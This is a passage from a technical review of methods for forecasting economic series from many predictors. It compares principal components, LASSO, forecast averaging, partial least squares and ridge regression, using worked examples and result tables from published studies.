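A vector autoregression with 126 series and 13 lags has more than 1,600 coefficients in each equation. *Multi-step forecasting with large vector autoregressions* (Pick and Carpay, 2020) compares several ways of making such a model usable, with 14 FRED-MD series as targets. Pick and Carpay chose the penalty and the number of components using data up to June 1986, before the test period began, so their test is a fairer guide than one that reports the best tuning in hindsight. The test period has 363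 forecasts at each horizon.

Pick and Carpay extracted components either from the predictors' latest values alone or from those values and their lags. They forecast several months ahead either directly or by repeating one-month forecasts. The table shows the average mean squared error of the best version of each method at each horizon, relative to using the historical mean as the forecast.

| Months ahead | Autoregression | Components | LASSO |
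|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.737 | 0.792 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.854 |
| 6 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| 12 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.943 |

LASSO beat components at every horizon, but its largest gain over the autoregression was about 2%. Much of its advantage over components seems to come from not making the forecast worse when the other series add little. LASSO can then drop nearly all of them, while a component enters the regression at full weight.

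The gap between the methods nearly closed during the financial crisis. For forecasts one month ahead, the ratios up to July 2007 were 0.83 for components and 0.75 for LASSO. Over the next two years, they were 0.68 and 0.67. Components easily capture a large shock that moves most series together, which may explain the change. The autoregression did slightly better than both during the crisis, with a ratio of 0.665.

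### Is economic data sparse?

These results would be easier to predict if economists knew whether a few predictors hold most of the useful information. Giannone and colleagues found that only one of six data sets was clearly sparse, but this result depends partly on their assumption that the non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution.

Many small coefficients can explain as much of the target's variance as a few larger ones. In their model, the share explained depends on the expected number of non-zero coefficients multiplied by the variance of those coefficients. For example, 130 standardised predictors explain about 12% of the target's variance if all of them matter and each coefficient has a variance of 0.001 (relative to the noise). They explain the same share if only 13 matter and the variance is 0.01. The overall fit does not distinguish these cases, so the result depends heavily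 on the assumed shape of the coefficients' distribution.

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, tested this on five of the six data sets by replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which makes very large coefficients more likely. With the heaviest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors in one macroeconomic data set had a better than even chance of belonging in the model. In a microeconomic data set, the number of such predictors fell from 106 of 138 under the normal distribution to 30.

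Fava and Lopes also added two series of random numbers to each data set. Under the original model, these had a 12% and a 21% chance of belonging in the model for the data set with 130 predictors, but a 71% and a 48% chance for a financial data set with 16 predictors and 68 observations. Fava and Lopes argue that the model can hardly distinguish a predictor with a tiny coefficient from one with none, so it includes too many. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since several predictors with inclusion chances near 50% had coefficients centred on zero. But they generated only one pair of random series for each data set, and 68 observations may be too few to settle the question.

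A similar dispute exists for vector autoregressions. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) compares prior distributions that range from sparse to dense, and finds that their order on this scale changes little after estimation. In its simulations, sparse priors recovered the true coefficients best when only a few were non-zero, and dense priors did best when all were non-zero.

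Fava and Lopes agree with Giannone and colleagues that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their remaining disagreement matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because a model with many tiny coefficients can give nearly the same forecast as one without them. Researchers can test directly on the data whether that forecast is more accurate than one based on a principal component.

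### Adding selected predictors to the components

In the example with 100 predictors, a component plus one well-chosen predictor did well whether the target followed the factor or one predictor's noise. A forecaster can build such a model in three steps:

1. Compute the components, and regress the target and every predictor on them.
2. Apply LASSO to the residuals, which selects predictors whose own movements help explain what the components miss.
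3. Forecast from the components and the selected predictors together.

Pesaran and Smith prove in their appendix that this gives the same coefficients as running LASSO on all the variables together with no penalty on the components. Removing the components also makes selection easier. In the example, regressing the predictors on the component lowers the correlation between each pair from 0.5 to about −0.01, so near-duplicates are no longer a problem. Real data would still contain some near-duplicates, because two measures of employment, for example, share more than the business cycle.

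The forecaster can also test whether the extra predictors are needed. Pesaran and Smith describe a procedure that adds one predictor at a time to a regression on the components and checks its t-statistic. Because this involves many tests, the threshold must rise with the number of candidates, K. At the 5% level, a standard normal variable exceeds the threshold with probability 0.05/(2K), so the threshold is about 3.5 for 100 candidates instead of the usual 1.96. When the target follows one predictor's noise, that predictor's t-statistic would be about 14 with 200 observations, so it would easily pass. When the target follows the factor, usually no predictor would pass, and the forecaster would use the component alone.

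Pesaran and Smith's forecasts of UK inflation show what can go wrong when LASSO adds predictors to a fixed set. The fixed set contained the level and latest change of UK inflation and of a trade-weighted average of foreign inflation, rather than principal components. LASSO chose the additional predictors from 52 candidates. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points for 2020 to early 2023.

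| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inflation only | 0.91 | 1.60 | 3.25 |
| UK and foreign inflation | 0.79 | 1.38 | 2.99 |
| LASSO alone | 0.97 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus LASSO | 0.88 | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| UK and foreign inflation, plus predictors that pass the test | 0.79 | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| Bank of England | 1.33 | 1.70 | 3.00 |

Adding LASSO to the fixed predictors doubled the error two quarters ahead. Cross-validation chose a smaller penalty once the main predictors were in the model (0.09 on average, compared with 0.26 for LASSO alone), and the model grew from about six predictors to 16. The stricter test avoided this, adding no predictors one quarter ahead and only money growth two quarters ahead, but it did not improve on the fixed predictors at any horizon.

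LASSO alone also made a large error in 2020. It had selected a measure of how far output was from its recent average, so when output collapsed in the second quarter, LASSO predicted a sharp fall in inflation that did not happen. An average over many series would have diluted some of that movement, though the pandemic affected most of them. The test shows how LASSO can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often, because it includes only 13 forecasts, all from an exceptional period.

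LASSO can also select among the components. Tu and Gao (2025), in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting*, first drop predictors with little relation to the target and rescale the rest, then extract components and apply LASSO to them. They forecast share returns, share price volatility, consumer prices and producer prices in China from 54 monthly indicators covering 1996 to 2019. Their method generally beat standard components and the elastic net, which mixes the LASSO and ridge penalties. Because the method also changes how the components are built, the comparison does not isolate LASSO's contribution.

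## 1999 to 2025: principal components against simple averages

Principal components and LASSO pool information by putting all the predictors into one forecasting model, while a simple average pools forecasts that each use one predictor. In 1984 Engle, Granger and Kraft argued that pooling information is better if the models are known. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, point out that forecasters have to estimate their models, and that averages of forecasts from small models often do better out of sample.

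### When half the predictors move the other way

Averaging the predictors themselves works only if they move in the same direction. If 50 of the loadings in the example with one factor behind 100 predictors are 1 and the other 50 are −1, the factor cancels out of the average, leaving only noise. The first principal component still recovers the factor, because its weights are positive for one half of the predictors and negative for the other. Its eigenvalue is still 50.5 and its expected squared error 1.015.

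Averaging 100 one-predictor forecasts also corrects for the signs of the loadings, because each regression estimates its own coefficient. If the target equals the factor plus noise of variance 1, the coefficient is 1/2 for a predictor with a loading of 1 and −1/2 for one with a loading of −1. Each forecast is then half the factor plus some noise from the predictor. Averaging removes nearly all of the predictors' noise but leaves only half the factor, which adds 1/4 to the expected squared error of 1 from the target's noise, for a total of about 1.25.

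The response is halved because half of each predictor's variance is noise, which halves the coefficient in a regression on that predictor alone. Averaging the forecasts reduces the noise but leaves the coefficients just as small. Noisier predictors would weaken the response further. If the factor explained only 20% of each predictor's variance, the average would have only 20% of the full response to the factor.

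This caution helps when the factor predicts the target only weakly. If the target's coefficient on the factor is β and its noise has variance σ², using the full estimate of β from T observations adds about σ²/T to the expected squared error. Using half of the estimate adds β²/4 + σ²/(4T), which is smaller if β² is less than 3σ²/T. With 200 observations, this means that the factor explains less than about 1.5% of the target's variance. The table shows the error each forecast adds, as a percentage of the noise variance.

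| Signal variance relative to noise | Forecasting the mean | First component | Average of 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the component is no better than the mean, but the average of forecasts still improves on it.

Averaging forecasts helps little when only a few predictors matter. In the earlier example, where four of 100 predictors respond to the factor that drives the target, the average retains only 2% of the signal. Its expected squared error is about 1.96, compared with 1.2 for a forecast from two principal components.

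### Why estimated weights often lose

Equal weights treat good and bad forecasts alike, so it seems easy to improve on them. For two forecasts with mean squared errors m₁ and m₂, whose errors have an average product of c, the best weight on the first is

(m₂ − c)/(m₁ + m₂ − 2c).

If m₁ is 1.0, m₂ is 1.2 and c is 0.8, the best weight on the first forecast is two-thirds. The combined forecast then has a mean squared error of 0.933, compared with 0.950 for equal weights. Estimating the weight from n past forecasts adds about 0.933/(n − 2), so the estimated weight improves on equal weights only if n is more than 58. The estimation error grows with the number of forecasts combined. Combining 12 forecasts requires 11 free weights, and estimating them from 58 past forecasts would add about 24% to the mean squared error.

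Huang and Lee add that the best weights may be close to equal anyway. This happens when the predictors are about equally useful, or when they are all so weak that their forecasts are about equally bad. If one forecast is clearly better than the others, equal weights do poorly.

They also compare an average of two one-predictor forecasts with a regression on both predictors, in a case where the regression is the true model. If both predictors have variance 1, a coefficient of θ and a correlation of ρ with each other, their condition for the equally weighted average to win becomes approximately

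σ²/T > θ²(1 − ρ)(1 − ρ²)/(3 − ρ).

With 100 observations and uncorrelated predictors, the average forecasts better if the predictors explain less than about 6% of the target's variance. With a correlation of 0.8, this threshold rises to about 52%, because the two predictors then carry much of the same information. In simulations, combining forecasts gained at most 2% with 100 observations, but 8% to 9% with 20.

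If the relationships are linear and stable, averaging cannot beat least squares in large samples, even if the regression omits a relevant variable. The average is itself a linear combination of the same predictors, and with enough data least squares finds the best such combination. Huang and Lee argue that averaging can do better when a variable is omitted, even in large samples, but in their simulations of this case with 1,000 observations, the simple average's gain was at most 0.2%.

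### Forecasting share returns

Share returns are a good test of cautious forecasting methods because any signal in them is faint. Huang and Lee forecast the excess return of US shares over safe assets from 1927 to 2003 data, using 12 predictors such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. The table gives mean squared errors relative to those of the historical mean.

| Forecast | Monthly, from 1969 | Monthly, from 1980 | Annual, from 1969 | Annual, from 1980 |
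|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of 12 forecasts | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.983 |
| One component | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.034 | 1.250 |
| Three components | 1.067 | 1.062 | 1.375 | 1.381 |
| Least squares on all 12 | 1.010 | 1.059 | 1.901 | 1.998 |

Of these forecasts, only the simple average beat the historical mean in every column. But the annual gain of 9% comes from only 35 forecasts, and most of it disappears when the test starts in 1980. The comparison is also somewhat unfavourable to principal components, because twelve predictors are few for estimating a factor.

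Estimating the combination weights worked badly in the annual data, where each estimation window had only 42 years. With weights from an unrestricted regression, the ratio from 1969 was 5.18. Huang and Lee then dropped the intercept and moved the weights step by step towards equality. The ratio fell from 4.31 to 2.26, then to 1.14, and then to 0.910, the same as for the simple average.

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) also found that the average of one-predictor forecasts beat a forecast that treats share returns as unpredictable. Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann (2012), in *Complete Subset Regressions*, extended this method to averages over all models with two predictors, all models with three, and so on. With 12 candidate predictors, there are 66 models with two predictors and 220 with three.

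The fewer predictors each model has, the more averaging shrinks the coefficients. If the K candidates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, averaging over all models with k predictors multiplies each least-squares coefficient by k/K, because each predictor appears in that share of the models. Correlation weakens this shrinkage, since each predictor also picks up part of the effect of those left out. In the example with 100 predictors, forecasts from models with k predictors capture k/(k + 1) of the factor's effect. Using two predictors instead of one raises this share from a half to two-thirds and lowers the expected squared error from 1.25 to about 1.12, and using three lowers the error to about 1.07.

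Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US share returns, with forecasts from 1965 to 2010. Models with two or three predictors gave an out-of-sample R² of about 4%, one percentage point more than models with one predictor. Ridge reached 2.8% at best and bagging 1.7%. Models with 11 or 12 predictors had an R² below −10%. The average over all 4,096 possible models also did worse than averages over models with one to six predictors. Most of the possible models have between five and seven predictors, which is too many for such a weak signal.

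These figures come from the settings that were best in hindsight. When the forecaster chose the settings from past performance, the R² was 1.5% for subset averages, 0.7% for ridge, 0.3% for bagging and negative for LASSO. The chosen settings always gave models with two or three predictors, so the fall from 4% to 1.5% is probably due more to a later test period than to poor choices. Even so, ignoring trading costs, an investor with moderate risk aversion would have gained the equivalent of more than 1% a year compared with using the historical mean. Elliott and colleagues did not test principal components.

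### Real activity and share prices in one test

Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, tested components and several kinds of average on the same 134 monthly US series. They used ten-year rolling windows to forecast 1970 to 2014. The table gives mean squared errors relative to an autoregression. The components and the subset averages also use past values of the target, and the last row averages forecasts from entire models, including those with components.

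| Forecast | Industrial production, 1 month | 12 months | Employment, 1 month | 12 months | S&P 500, 1 month | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.878 | 0.652 | 0.856 | 0.825 | 0.996 | 1.133 |
| Average, one predictor per model | 0.969 | 0.933 | 1.086 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Average, 10 predictors per model | 0.848 | 0.674 | 0.898 | 0.771 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| Average, 20 predictors per model | 0.848 | 0.636 | 0.860 | 0.735 | 1.039 | 1.054 |
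| Average of entire models | 0.834 | 0.635 | 0.817 | 0.724 | 0.971 | 0.976 |

The results fit the example well. For industrial production twelve months ahead, principal components reduced the error by 35%, while the average of one-predictor models reduced it by only 7%. For the S&P 500 at the same horizon, components raised the error by 13%, and the one-predictor average lowered it by 2%. Averages over models with 20 predictors shrink forecasts much less and, like components, did very well for real activity and poorly for share prices.

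This helps explain why components beat averaged forecasts in Stock and Watson's working paper but not in Eickmeier and Ziegler's meta-analysis. Such results depend on how predictable the targets are and on which forecasts are averaged. An average of whole models includes some that already respond strongly to the factors, so it doesn't respond too weakly, as one-predictor forecasts do.

The average of entire models did best for the S&P 500 up to four months ahead, but its gains over the autoregression were not significant at the 10% level. The one-predictor average had a smaller gain of 1.5% one month ahead, which was significant at the 1% level, probably because its forecasts deviated so little from the autoregression's. Weighting the models by past accuracy helped slightly for industrial production, lowering the twelve-month ratio from 0.635 to 0.613, but it raised the S&P 500 ratio from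 0.976 to 0.984.

Cautious methods did relatively worse in recessions, when a factor model gave the best twelve-month-ahead forecast of the S&P 500 among all the methods tested, with a ratio of 0.736. At other times, the one-predictor average was best, with a ratio of 0.987. The recession figure probably overstates the accuracy a forecaster could achieve, because Leroux and colleagues picked the best of 24 methods in hindsight and the period contains few recessions.

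Neither approach did well for changes in consumer price inflation, where an autoregression, which uses only the target's own past, was best at most horizons. Twelve months ahead, the one-predictor average had a ratio of 1.537. Each regression in that average combined its predictor with only the latest value of the target, while the autoregression could use more lags, so averaging may have little to do with the poor result.

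### Components taken from forecasts

As a compromise, Chan, Stock and Watson proposed in 1999 to compute principal components from a panel of forecasts and regress the target on them. Huang and Lee describe the method as assuming that the forecasters share the same information and differ only in their models and estimation errors. The forecasts then have a single common factor, which is the best prediction of the target from that information.

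The simple average is a special case in which every forecast has the same loading and the regression coefficient is 1. In the example with one factor and 100 predictors, all the one-predictor forecasts are equally informative, so their first principal component is proportional to their average. Regressing the target on this component restores the full response to the factor and brings the expected squared error back to about 1.015.

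Components of forecasts also depend partly on the target. A useless predictor gets a coefficient near zero, so its forecast hardly varies and receives little weight. In the example with four useful predictors, the first component of all 100 predictors does not capture the relevant factor. With 200 observations, the first component of the 100 forecasts usually does, because the four useful forecasts vary much more than the other 96.

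For share returns, this advantage did not outweigh the extra estimation. In Huang and Lee's monthly tests, the first component of the 12 forecasts had ratios of 0.986 from 1969 and 0.990 from 1980, close to those of the simple average. In the annual tests, its ratios were 1.003 and 1.101, compared with 0.910 and 0.983 for the simple average. The regression has to estimate the size of the response, and it removes the damping of the forecasts that helps when the signal is weak.

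Poncela and co-authors (2011) later used the method to combine a fairly small and varied set of macroeconomic forecasts. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (Uniejewski and Maciejowska, 2022) applied it to a much larger panel of 673 forecasts of the next day's hourly electricity prices. All the forecasts came from one model, estimated on windows of 56 to 728 days. Most were nearly identical, since adding one day to a two-year window hardly changes the estimates.

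Their method has four steps:

1. For each hour, subtract the mean of the 673 forecasts from each forecast and from the actual price, and divide by the standard deviation of the forecasts.
2. Compute the principal components of the standardised forecasts.
3. Regress the standardised price on the components over the latest 182 days.
4. Use the latest components to predict the standardised price, and convert the result back to the original units.

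The simple average is therefore the starting point, and the components describe how the forecasts differ from one another. Uniejewski and Maciejowska also estimated the regression by LASSO with 20 components. They call this method LPCA, but it doesn't use local principal components. They tested the methods over 916 days in four electricity markets: Germany, Scandinavia, Spain and part of the United States. The table gives the average reduction in mean absolute error compared with always using the 728-day window. They used BIC to choose the number of components and the LASSO penalties.

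| Combination | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Simple average of 673 forecasts | 6.6% |
| Principal components | 9.3% |
| LASSO on the 673 forecasts | 9.7% |
| LASSO on 20 components | 10.3% |
| Simple average of three short and three long windows | 9.9% |

Equal weights were easier to beat here, probably because the 182 days supplied 4,368 hourly prices for estimating the regression. The simple average was also weaker because hundreds of near-identical forecasts from long windows dominated it. An equally weighted average of forecasts from only six windows removed most of its disadvantage, but choosing those windows relied on earlier research into electricity prices. LASSO on the individual forecasts was sensitive to tuning. With AIC instead of BIC, it raised the error by 6%, while LASSO on the components still reduced it by 10%.

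### The simple average as a common factor

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, also start from the simple average and try to improve on it. They write each forecast fᵢ as the average f̄ plus its own deviation dᵢ, so that any weights βᵢ that sum to one give the combined forecast

f̄ + Σᵢ βᵢdᵢ.

The forecaster then regresses the simple average's past errors on the deviations, with a penalty or a stopping rule to prevent overfitting. If no deviation helps, the forecast stays at the simple average. In one version, called boosting, the forecaster repeatedly adds a tiny amount of whichever deviation reduces the past errors most. A fuller model also uses principal components to extract up to two more common factors from the deviations.

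Lee and Lee made one-predictor forecasts from 119 monthly US series. They used 120 months to estimate each forecast, 480 months to estimate the combination, and the last 120 months, ending in December 2019, to test it. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the simple average, using boosting.

| Target | Deviations only, 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | With extra factors, 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
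|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.961 | 1.014 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 1.010 | 0.999 |
| Consumer prices | 0.883 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 0.902 | 0.970 | 1.020 |
| Consumption price index | 0.866 | 0.932 | 1.014 | 0.911 | 0.969 | 1.027 |
| Industrial production | 0.985 | 1.086 | 0.961 | 1.078 | 1.144 | 1.019 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.948 | 1.043 | 1.055 | 1.137 |

Using selected deviations reduced the error by 12% to 13% for both price indexes and unemployment one month ahead. These gains were significant at the 5% level, but those for prices disappeared by three months. Adding common factors made the forecast worse in 12 of the 15 cases. Lee and Lee suggest that the simple average already captures the main common factor, so estimating others adds more error than information. Extracting the extra factors only from forecasts related to the target often worked better than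 standard components, but generally no better than leaving the extra factors out. Ordinary least squares on all 119 forecasts raised the one-month error by 18% to 106%.

With 480 months of past forecasts, Lee and Lee's method beat equal weights at short horizons. They did not test principal components as a separate forecast, so the results do not show whether the method would beat them. The simple average is also a weak benchmark when the signal is strong, because it responds too little. Their method keeps the average's coefficient fixed at 1, so it cannot always correct this. In the example with one factor and 100 equally informative predictors, the deviations contain only noise, and the combined forecast would still respond only half as much as it should. Estimating a coefficient on the average would fix the problem in that case, but would lose the caution that helps with share returns.

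## 2008 to 2026: weak factors and components built for the target

Ordinary principal components are computed without using the target, so the leading ones may not help forecast it, as in the earlier example where 96 of 100 predictors responded to the wrong factor. The factor that drives the target may also be weak, meaning it moves only a few predictors or moves them only slightly. Predictors that don't respond to a factor make it harder to find, and Boivin and Ng showed in 2006 that a larger data set can give worse factor forecasts.

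### A factor in five of 100 predictors

Suppose that five of 100 predictors each equal a factor plus their own noise, both with variance 1, and the other 95 are pure noise. Any two of the five have a correlation of 0.5, so the factor's eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. All the other eigenvalues are 1 or less, so with unlimited data the first component would be the average of the five.

In a finite sample, however, the largest noise eigenvalue is about (1 + √(N/T))². If the factor's true eigenvalue is d, its sample eigenvalue is about

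d × [1 + (N/T)/(d − 1)],

provided that d is greater than 1 + √(N/T). Otherwise the factor disappears into the noise, and the first component is almost unrelated to it. The table applies these standard large-sample formulas to the example. The last column shows how much of the factor's variance the first component captures at a new date, using weights from the past sample.

| Observations | Largest noise eigenvalue | Factor's eigenvalue | Share of factor captured |
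|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 78% |
| 200 | 2.91 | 3.75 | 73% |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 63% |
| 50 | 5.83 | 6.00 | 42% |
| 25 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0% |

A simple average of the right five predictors would capture 83% in every row. If the factor explained only a quarter of each predictor's variance instead of half, its true eigenvalue would be 2, and the component would fail to capture it with 100 observations or fewer. The usual criteria for choosing the number of factors don't help. Even when the factor explains half of each predictor's variance and there are 400 observations, the component explains only 3.4% of the total variance, too little for any of Bai and Ng's ICp criteria to include it.

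### Selecting predictors before computing components

In 2008 Bai and Ng proposed computing components only from "targeted predictors". The method has three steps:

1. Regress the target on one predictor at a time, along with the target's own lags, and keep the predictors whose t-statistics exceed a threshold. Alternatively, run LASSO or a similar method on all the predictors and keep those with non-zero coefficients.
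2. Compute principal components from the selected predictors.
3. Regress the target on these components and forecast as usual.

Suppose the target in the example equals the factor plus noise of variance 1, and there are 50 observations. Each useful predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and a t-statistic of about 4. Nearly all five useful predictors should pass a threshold of 2.58, along with about one of the 95 useless ones. The first component of the selected series then captures about 80% of the factor, compared with 42% without selection.

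The t-test screens each predictor separately, so it can keep a whole group of near-duplicates, which then dominate the component. LASSO tends to keep only one or two of them. Either way, the forecaster has to repeat the selection at each forecast date using only past data.

In 2004, Bair and Tibshirani predicted the survival of cancer patients from gene activity by first selecting genes and then computing principal components from those genes. Giglio, Xiu and Zhang note in *Prediction When Factors are Weak* that Bai and Ng found targeting helpful in macroeconomic forecasting but did not justify it theoretically.

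### Weighting predictors by their link to the target

Selection gives each predictor full weight or none. Huang and co-authors instead multiply each standardised predictor by its slope in a regression of the target on that predictor alone, then compute principal components from the scaled predictors. In the example with 100 observations, the useful predictors keep about half their variance and the useless ones about 2%, so the factor easily dominates the first component.

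Apart from a constant, a scaled predictor is the forecast from a regression on that predictor alone. This method is therefore closely related to Chan, Stock and Watson's earlier proposal to compute components from a panel of forecasts.

Partial least squares adds up the scaled predictors instead of computing components from them. Groen and Kapetanios (2008), in *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, describe the procedure:

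1. Compute the covariance between the target and each standardised predictor.
2. Multiply each predictor by its covariance and add up the results. This gives the first combination.
3. Regress the target and every predictor on this combination, and keep the residuals.
4. Repeat the steps on the residuals to get further combinations, then forecast from a regression of the target on all of them.

The first combination is proportional to the simple average of the one-predictor forecasts, and the final regression restores the full response that the average lacks. But small errors in the 95 useless covariances add up. In the example with 50 observations, the first combination captures about 55% of the factor, compared with 42% for the ordinary component and 80% when predictors are selected first.

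Kelly and Pruitt's three-pass regression filter, which they circulated in 2012, reaches a similar result through three sets of regressions:

1. For each predictor, regress its values over time on the later values of the target, and record the slope.
2. At each date, regress the values of all the predictors on their slopes. The coefficient is the estimate of the factor at that date.
3. Regress the target on the estimated factor over time, and use the latest estimate to forecast.

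The forecaster can replace the target in the first pass with other series, such as one that economic theory suggests. Partial least squares is a special case of the filter in which the predictors are standardised, the first two passes have no intercepts, and the first pass uses the target and its residuals. A later version of the filter lets the slopes change over time.

Kelly and Pruitt proved that partial least squares matches ordinary principal components in large samples when the factors are strong and the target depends only on them. Partial least squares can therefore do better only in smaller samples, when factors are weak, or when the target also depends on movements specific to individual predictors.

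### Overfitting when there is nothing to predict

Components built using the target are also more likely to fit chance patterns. Suppose 100 predictors are pure noise, unrelated to the target, and there are 100 observations. One partial least squares combination would appear to explain about half of the target's variance in the sample, while an ordinary principal component would explain about 1%. In new data, the partial least squares forecast would raise the expected squared error by about 25%, and the principal component forecast by 0.25%.

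These are approximations, but they agree with a proof by Giglio and colleagues that when N and T grow together and the predictors are useless, the component forecast shrinks to zero but the partial least squares forecast does not.

Their simulations show the same risk when the target is predictable. They used three strong factors, 200 predictors and 60 observations, with a target that depended on its own past and the third factor. The mean squared error of partial least squares, excluding unforecastable noise, was 0.17 with two combinations but 0.70 with five. For ordinary principal components, it was 0.15 with either three or five components. The extra components did little harm because their weights had not been fitted to the target.

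### Repeating the selection

Selecting predictors only once can fail when there are several factors. Giglio and colleagues give an example in which the target depends on two factors, one that moves every predictor and one that moves only a few. Every predictor is then correlated with the target, so selection removes none of them and the weak factor goes undetected.

Selection can also remove predictors that are needed. Suppose that factors A and B are independent and have equal variance, and that the target equals A. Half of the predictors respond to A + B, and the other half respond only to B. The second half is uncorrelated with the target, so selection drops it. The remaining predictors reveal only A + B, which explains half of the target's variance. The forecaster needs the dropped predictors to measure B and subtract it from A + B.

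Giglio and colleagues solve both problems by repeating the selection:

1. Keep a fixed number of the predictors that are most correlated with the target.
2. Compute their first principal component.
3. Regress the target and all the predictors, including those not selected, on this component, and keep the residuals.
4. Repeat these steps on the residuals until few predictors are still related to what remains of the target.
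5. Forecast from all the components found.

In the second example, the first round finds A + B. Removing it leaves the dropped predictors correlated with the rest of the target, so the second round selects them and finds A − B. The two components together recover A.

The paper also shows when ordinary components fail. If a factor affects N₀ of N predictors with T observations each, components can recover it when N/(N₀T) goes to zero as the sample grows. If this ratio instead approaches a constant δ, the forecast responds to the factor by only 1/(1 + δ) of the correct amount, even when the noise is independent over time with constant variance. For example, if 20 of 1,000 predictors respond to the factor with loadings of 1, the factor and the noise each have variance 1, and there are 50 observations, then δ is 1 and the forecast moves only half as much as it should. Partial least squares has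 the same bias.

This result applies when the forecaster computes the weights from past data and applies them to the latest values. The usual method, which includes the latest date when computing the components, can avoid the bias in this special case. Giglio and colleagues still prefer fixing the weights first, because the usual method can become erratic if the latest period is unusually volatile.

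The table gives mean squared errors from their simulations, again leaving out unforecastable noise. In every row, about 100 predictors respond strongly to the useful factor. Each method uses settings chosen by cross-validation.

| Predictors | Observations | Ordinary components | Partial least squares | Repeated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
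| 2,000 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 120 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Repeated selection barely raises the error when the factor is strong and cuts it by 41% to 46% when the factor is weak. However, it requires an extra choice of how many predictors to keep in each round. The method resembles ordinary principal components if it keeps too many and overfits if it keeps too few. It can also miss factors unrelated to the target, but this does not harm the forecast.

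Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Forecasting economic time series in the presence of weak factors*, combine several of these ideas. They scale each predictor by its slope, then repeat selection, extraction and projection on the scaled predictors. Selecting predictors beforehand with a method such as the elastic net improved the forecasts significantly. Their procedure beat ordinary components consistently in simulations and generally for macroeconomic series and asset returns. But it uses the target at several stages, so it has more chances to overfit.

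### Partial least squares and ridge on US data

Groen and Kapetanios compared ordinary principal components with partial least squares and Bayesian regression in the form of ridge regression. They let the target depend directly on all the predictors, not only on a few factors. They proved that, in this setting, components are guaranteed to give the best possible forecast in large samples only if the factors are nearly as strong as the standard theory assumes. Ridge can still do so when the factors are weaker, as long as no small group of predictors dominates.

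They also proved that partial least squares with one combination fits the target as well as possible when the predictors are only weakly correlated. The proof requires N to be small relative to √T, so the result does not necessarily contradict Giglio and colleagues. With 100 predictors, this requirement means far more than 10,000 observations, which no macroeconomic data set has.

Partial least squares and ridge regression beat principal components in most of Groen and Kapetanios's simulations with weak factors, but the size of the gains is doubtful. With 100 predictors, 200 observations and half of the target's variance forecastable, the mean squared error relative to components was 0.25 for partial least squares and 0.28 for ridge. A ratio below 0.5 is possible only if the component forecast is worse than forecasting the target's mean. The ratios were even lower with a strong factor, at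 0.20 and 0.18, so weak factors cannot be the main reason for the gains. A more likely reason is that the target also depended on each predictor's own noise, which a single component misses.

The ranking could reverse in short samples with a weaker signal. When there were 50 observations and a fifth of the target's variance was forecastable, the ratio was 1.27 for partial least squares and 1.08 for ridge.

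The test on US data is more informative. Groen and Kapetanios used 105 monthly predictors and expanding windows, and stopped in 2006 to avoid the financial crisis. The table gives the root mean squared errors of forecasts twelve months ahead, relative to those from ordinary principal components.

| Target | Period | Partial least squares | Ridge | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 1972–2006 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 1.037 |
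| | 1985–2006 | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Unemployment rate | 1972–2006 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.991 |
| | 1985–2006 | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.985 |
| Industrial production | 1972–2006 | 0.798 | 0.847 | 0.902 |
| | 1985–2006 | 0.972 | 0.933 | 0.890 |
| Federal funds rate | 1972–2006 | 1.004 | 1.031 | 1.157 |
| | 1985–2006 | 1.030 | 0.955 | 1.077 |

The largest gain was for industrial production over the whole period, where partial least squares reduced the mean squared error by 36%. But since 1985, its gain over components was only 6%, and the autoregression beat both. For inflation since 1985, a no-change forecast had a ratio of 0.849, better than any method in the table. The methods were about equally accurate at forecasting unemployment one month ahead.

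The tuning in Groen and Kapetanios's comparison also favours the newer methods. They chose the ridge penalty and the number of partial least squares combinations by forecast errors over the previous three years, but chose the number of ordinary components by ICp2, which ignores the target. Choosing the number of components by forecast errors too might have narrowed the gap.

### Ridge and random projections under weaker loadings

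With random projections, the forecaster forms k combinations of the predictors with random weights, regresses the target on them, and averages the forecasts over many draws of the weights. Like ridge, this shrinks the principal components gradually instead of keeping some and dropping the rest.

Boot and Keijsers compared both methods with ordinary components when loadings are weaker than the standard theory assumes. They measured a factor's strength by an exponent α, with the sum of its squared loadings growing in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of predictors. A strong factor has an α of 1. With 100 predictors and an α of 0.5, a factor is about as strong as one that fully drives ten of the predictors and has no effect on the rest.

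When N and T grow at the same rate and the noise is correlated over time, the distance from the best possible forecast shrinks at the slower of two rates:

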